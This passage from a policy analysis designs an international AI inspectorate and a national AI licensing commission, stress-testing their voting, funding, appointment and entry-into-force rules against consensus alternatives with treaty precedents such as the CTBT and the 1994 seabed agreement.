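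A new body also needs rules of procedure before its members have agreed on any. The treaty that created the Global Green Growth Institute, a development organisation in Seoul, requires the assembly to adopt its rules by consensus at its first session, but keeps the rules of the institute's predecessor, a foundation, in force "until otherwise decided". The inspectorate has no predecessor, so its founders attach a full set of rules to the charter, and two thirds of the members can change those rules later.

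The WTO's dispute rules offer wording that could be adapted for states that refuse access. Once a member has broken an agreement, the rules presume that it has harmed the others and leave it to rebut the charge. The inspectorate presumes the breach itself if a state keeps inspectors out for 30 days and also refuses inspectors from a neutral country. The state then has to disprove it.

### Entry into force without a required state

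Of the 44 states that must ratify the test ban treaty before it takes effect, 35 have done so, according to *History of the Treaty* from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The missing nine are China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, the United States and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even if eight of the nine ratified, the last could still keep the treaty out of force. Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that the United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume testing.

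Such a list is risky even if the states on it are friendly. If each of 44 states independently had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, there would be only about a 10 per cent chance that all of them did (0.95^44).

The parties cannot easily shorten the list either. They can amend the treaty only once it is in force, and even then one negative vote defeats an amendment. Until then, the states that have ratified hold conferences on how to speed up the remaining ratifications, and those conferences decide by consensus. The CTBT Article XIV Conference's *Draft Final Declaration and Measures to Promote the Entry into Force* (2025), the text the September 2025 conference worked from, called the prospect of entry into force "unclear".

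The negotiators included the list because a test ban without the states able to build nuclear weapons would have bound mainly countries with nothing to test. Some nuclear powers also refused to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test. India objected to the clause in 1996 as unprecedented and contrary to customary international law, and the clause gave India a veto over the whole treaty.

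Signatories have kept part of the system running through a preparatory commission, set up in November 1996, that operates a worldwide network of monitoring stations. But the commission cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty is in force. Its funding is also in trouble, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

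The inspectorate can start once any 25 states ratify the charter. If each of 60 states had a 50 per cent chance of ratifying and decided independently, at least 25 would ratify about 92 per cent of the time. A lower threshold would bring the charter into force sooner. The Seoul institute's treaty needed only three ratifications and took effect four months after opening for signature. But three states could not fill a council of 21 or pay for many inspections.

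Some states could begin even earlier. A 1994 agreement on deep-sea mining changed the terms of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea so that industrial countries would accept them. The agreement, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (2019), applied provisionally from 16 November 1994 to states that had supported it in the General Assembly, unless they gave notice that they would not take part. Provisional application could last four years at most. A similar clause would let inspections start among willing signatories while their parliaments debated ratification, though some constitutions do not allow this.

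### Testing the inspectorate

The tests compare the inspectorate with a version whose members make every decision by consensus, including appointments. Its nine experts serve four-year terms and cannot stay on while awaiting a replacement, and seven of them must attend meetings. Its council needs 14 of its 21 members present. One state provides $75 million of the $100 million budget, and the reserve is $5 million. The charter names states that must ratify it.

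| Test | Model rules | Consensus version |
|---|---|---|
| The largest payer stops paying | Full budget for four years, then 90 per cent of it | Full budget for 24 days, then 25 per cent of it |
| One state blocks every appointment for four years | No interruption | The panel stops after 11 to 16 months |
| Council members boycott meetings | 11 absentees cause a week's delay; 15 stop the meeting | Eight absentees stop the meeting |
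| The host state refuses visas | Meetings move within two weeks | Meetings stop until the host relents |
| The state with the leading AI developers stays out | Work starts, but covers a minority of AI computing | Work never starts if the charter names that state |

If the largest payer withheld its $10 million a year, the $40 million reserve would cover the gap for four years. The inspectorate splits its budget into administrative and verification costs, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for the OPCW, and cuts inspections last. Even without the reserve, the $90 million still coming in would pay for all $60 million of inspections if the inspectorate cut everything else by a quarter. The consensus version would have $25 million, enough for about two fifths of its inspections even if it spent nothing on anything else. If the two largest payers stopped together, the model reserve would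 last two years.

**Appointments.** One state among 60 cannot defeat a majority ballot. If it found 29 allies and deadlocked the assembly, and the judges of the International Court of Justice also refused to appoint anyone, the panel would stop after seven to eight years. One term ends each year, with a year's holdover, so at most four experts would have gone after four years, and three of the remaining five would be a quorum. The director-general's post is more exposed because only one person holds it, so the charter names a deputy to take over if the holdover runs out.

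**Boycotts.** A finding of breach needs 11 votes in favour, so 11 states could prevent one by staying away, but they would be a majority of the council. At a second meeting, seven members could handle inspections, agendas and other business that needs fewer votes. In the consensus version, a hostile member would not need a boycott, because it could attend and object.

**Visas.** Under both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the test ban treaty, conferences meet at headquarters unless the conference decides otherwise. A host could prevent the quorum needed for that decision by refusing visas to enough delegates. In a body that decides by consensus, it could also object to the move. The inspectorate's director-general can therefore move any meeting online, or to a second office in another country, if visas have not arrived two weeks beforehand. When the United States refused a visa to the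 Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat in 1988, the UN General Assembly was able to move its debate to Geneva to hear him because it votes by majority. The second office would also keep a third of the staff and copies of all the records, which would mean paying for two buildings.

**Membership.** Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing performance in its survey of AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. On those figures, an inspectorate without the United States could reach about a quarter of the total, and one without either country about a tenth. Either inspectorate could test models that companies from non-member countries sold to its members, and inspect data centres they built on members' territory, but it could not monitor the training they did in their home countries.

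In the invented agency, Estmark had eight chances to stop Norvia's request for an inspection. Under the model rules, it would need allies to stop the request in the council, and it could not use money or appointments to block the inspection quickly. It could still refuse to let the inspectors in, but after 30 days it would have to disprove a breach. It could also give notice that it was leaving, but leaving would take a year, and inspectors would visit every site it had declared as soon as the notice arrived.

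### A version with a narrow veto

The governments with the most to lose might reject these rules, however carefully balanced. A second version of the charter would give each of the five host states a veto over penalties and new limits on training, but not over inspections, reports, findings of a breach, appointments, the budget or meetings. Russia and China are in a similar position on Iran, where they can lose a vote at the IAEA and still block new sanctions in the Security Council.

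The share of proposals blocked depends on how many states can veto alone. Suppose each of the five host states independently has an 80 per cent chance of accepting a tighter limit. If each could veto alone, they would stop about 67 per cent of proposals (1 − 0.8^5). Under the main model, where three of the five must agree, they would stop about 6 per cent.

The 1994 deep-sea mining agreement created a group veto in the 36-member council of the International Seabed Authority, which governs mining in international waters. It divided the council into chambers, three of which have four members each, for the largest consumers of the minerals, the largest investors and the largest exporters. Two thirds of those voting can decide a question of substance unless a majority of any one chamber opposes it, so it takes three states in a chamber of four to block. But the agreement kept a single-state veto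 over financial decisions. The council and assembly have to base these decisions on the recommendations of a finance committee, which must include the five largest payers and decides questions of substance by consensus.

The agreement also reserved a council seat for the state with the largest economy when the convention took effect, the United States. The concessions worked on most of the countries they targeted. Germany, France, Japan and Britain all joined between 1994 and 1997. The United States took part provisionally until 1998, but the Senate never approved the treaty and the seat remains empty.

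The United States has since gone ahead under its own law. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, expects a decision by mid-December 2026 on its application to the US government to mine in international waters (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). The areas covered by American claims now rival the Authority's licences in size (Mongabay, *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, 2026). A veto can remove one of a government's reasons for staying out, but the government may have others.

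Under the narrow-veto charter, the oversight body could not punish the host states, or probably their close allies, and it would lose most chances to tighten the rules. The charter's timetable would protect the limits for four years. After that, any host state could block a further reduction, and the limits would in effect loosen as algorithms improved. Smaller members would lose some of their equality, and a few might leave.

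Drafters can reduce the damage by giving the veto only to states that have joined and paid their dues, and by recalculating the list of host states every three years. Regular updates would also give a government that wanted a veto a reason to declare all its computing. The deep-sea agreement instead reserved a seat for the state with the largest economy on one date, and that state would keep the seat even if another overtook it. The charter could also require a public debate after each veto, as the UN General Assembly has done for Security Council vetoes since 2022. Russia still used its veto to end the North Korea panel in 2024.

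Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on who accepts it. If both the United States and China joined, inspectors could reach about nine tenths of the computing in Epoch AI's survey, and reliable information about both countries would probably be worth more than the power to fine a group of smaller states. If neither joined, the concession would have weakened the charter for nothing. The founders could therefore put the veto in a separate protocol that takes effect only if at least two of the three states with the most AI computing ratify it within three years. Neither the United States nor China could block the protocol alone, but they could block it together.

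### The national commission

The national commission has seven seats. It licenses the largest training runs, investigates developers and fines those that break the rules.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Terms | One seven-year term each, with one ending every year; up to a year's holdover |
| Appointments | The president nominates and the legislature confirms. After 120 days without a result, the chief justice appoints from a list drawn up by the national academy of sciences |
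| Quorum | A majority of the commissioners in office, never fewer than three; three at a second meeting a week later |
| Investigations | Staff open them; a majority of the commissioners in office can stop one within ten days |
| Licences and fines | Majority of votes cast |
| New rules | Four votes in favour |
| Late licences | The run stays on hold for up to 120 days. The chief licensing officer then has 14 days to decide and give reasons, and the commissioners can overturn the decision by a majority |
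| Money | Half from a fixed yearly transfer from the treasury, adjusted for inflation; half from a levy on developers. No company pays more than 10 per cent of the budget. The reserve is half a year's budget |
| Mandate | No end date for investigations and reporting; the licensing threshold lapses every five years unless the legislature renews it |
| Start | 180 days after the law passes. The head of the national standards institute runs inspections until four commissioners take office |

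The last rule stops a president from delaying the law by nominating nobody. The rule on late licences needs equally firm wording, because a deadline achieves little if members can dispute what happens when it expires. Under the deep-sea mining agreement, if the council has not finished its mining rules within two years of a state's request, it must still "consider and provisionally approve" a pending application. Nauru made such a request in 2021. When the two years ended in July 2023, the council had not finished the rules, and governments disagreed about whether it had to approve an application.

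A 10 per cent cap cannot apply to the treasury, since no other payer could replace it. Covering the treasury's half of the budget for four years would take a reserve equal to two years' total spending, which few legislatures would leave idle. The half-year reserve would cover that half for one year. After that, the levy would still pay for licensing and inspections if they cost less than half the budget.

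In the comparison version, commissioners serve four-year terms and cannot stay on after their terms end. The quorum is fixed at five, and every commissioner present must agree to a decision. The legislature provides the whole budget by annual vote, and the reserve is 8 per cent of that budget.

| Test | Model rules | Consensus version |
|---|---|---|
| The treasury stops paying | Full budget for a year, then half | Full budget for 29 days, then nothing |
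| Nobody fills any seat for four years | The quorum holds for five to six years | The quorum fails after 14 to 21 months |
| Commissioners boycott meetings | Four absentees cause a week's delay; five stop the meeting | Three absentees stop the meeting |
| A president dismisses four commissioners | Three carry on, without power to make new rules | The commission stops the same day |

The consensus version's reserve would not have outlasted the 43-day American government shutdown of 2025.

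The appointments test assumes that the chief justice also fails to act. American drafters would have to rely on the test's result, because the US Constitution requires the president to nominate such officials and the Senate to confirm them. A US commission could therefore have a holdover clause but no appointing authority.

Dismissal is harder to withstand. If a president removed the four commissioners with the most time left and nominated nobody, the three who remained would be near the end of their terms. With the holdover, the commission would fall below three members one to two years later. But after *Trump v. Slaughter*, an American president could probably dismiss a fifth commissioner the same day, leaving only two. More likely, the president would keep the friendly commissioners and let them run the commission, as happened at the FTC. Where the constitution allows it, a rule that commissioners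 stay in office until an independent tribunal confirms the grounds for removal would keep all seven at work during the dispute.

Staff could keep investigating after the last commissioner left, because there would be no majority to stop them, but they could not issue fines. The law pauses time limits in the meantime and lets anyone harmed by a violation sue the developer if the commission does nothing for 120 days. In American federal courts, a former employee might be able to sue, but a citizen who was merely worried about AI usually would not.

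The tests on visas and membership do not apply within one country, but a developer could move its training abroad. If the largest developer left and stopped paying its 10 per cent, the reserve would cover the gap for five years. The commission could no longer inspect the training but could still require a licence to sell the resulting model at home.

### Failures that no drafting prevents

A state that expects to win a race for advanced AI may refuse to join on any terms, and a member may hide a data centre that nobody reports. The inspectorate can presume a breach when a government refuses to let inspectors in, but it cannot force entry. If that government is also the main supplier of AI chips to the council's members, some of them may abstain. A finding still needs 11 states willing to vote for it in public, and governments can leave a right to vote unused, as WTO members have for thirty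 years.

Two governments acting together can also undermine the inspectorate in a way that one cannot. If the United States and China agreed to ignore it, the other members could keep meeting, publish reports and pay their staff, but they would have little left to inspect.

A domestic legislature can repeal the commission's law, lower the levy or cancel the treasury's transfer, but only by passing a new law in public. In the United States, the president would have to sign that law, or two thirds of each chamber would have to override a veto.
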